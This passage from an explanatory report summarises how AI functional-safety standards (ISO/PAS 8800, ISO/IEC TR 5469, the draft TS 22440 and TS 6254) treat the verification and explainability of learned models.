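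ISO/PAS 8800 also lists causal Bayesian networks and counterfactual analysis among its techniques. Causal Bayesian networks are graphs of causes with probabilities attached, and counterfactual analysis asks what would have happened under different conditions. Engineers can apply both to variables such as brightness or distance without assigning a meaning to any neuron.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 describes two general ways to verify a learned model. One is to extract knowledge of its behaviour that people can understand, which the report calls generally more difficult. The other is to examine how developers built the system, including its data and tests. Most of the report's advice on verification follows this second approach. The report says that sufficiently explainable AI would let engineers assure learned algorithms much as they assure other software, but that demanding such explanations for every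 system is currently impractical.

The international standards bodies are preparing a more detailed specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. Its first part will set requirements for properties, risk factors, methods and system architectures, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards institute DIN. The scope given there does not mention explainability. The third part, which will contain examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. A separate specification from ISO/IEC (2025), TS 6254, covers approaches to explainability for AI in general. It describes how to meet different people's needs for explanations, and is not a functional-safety standard.
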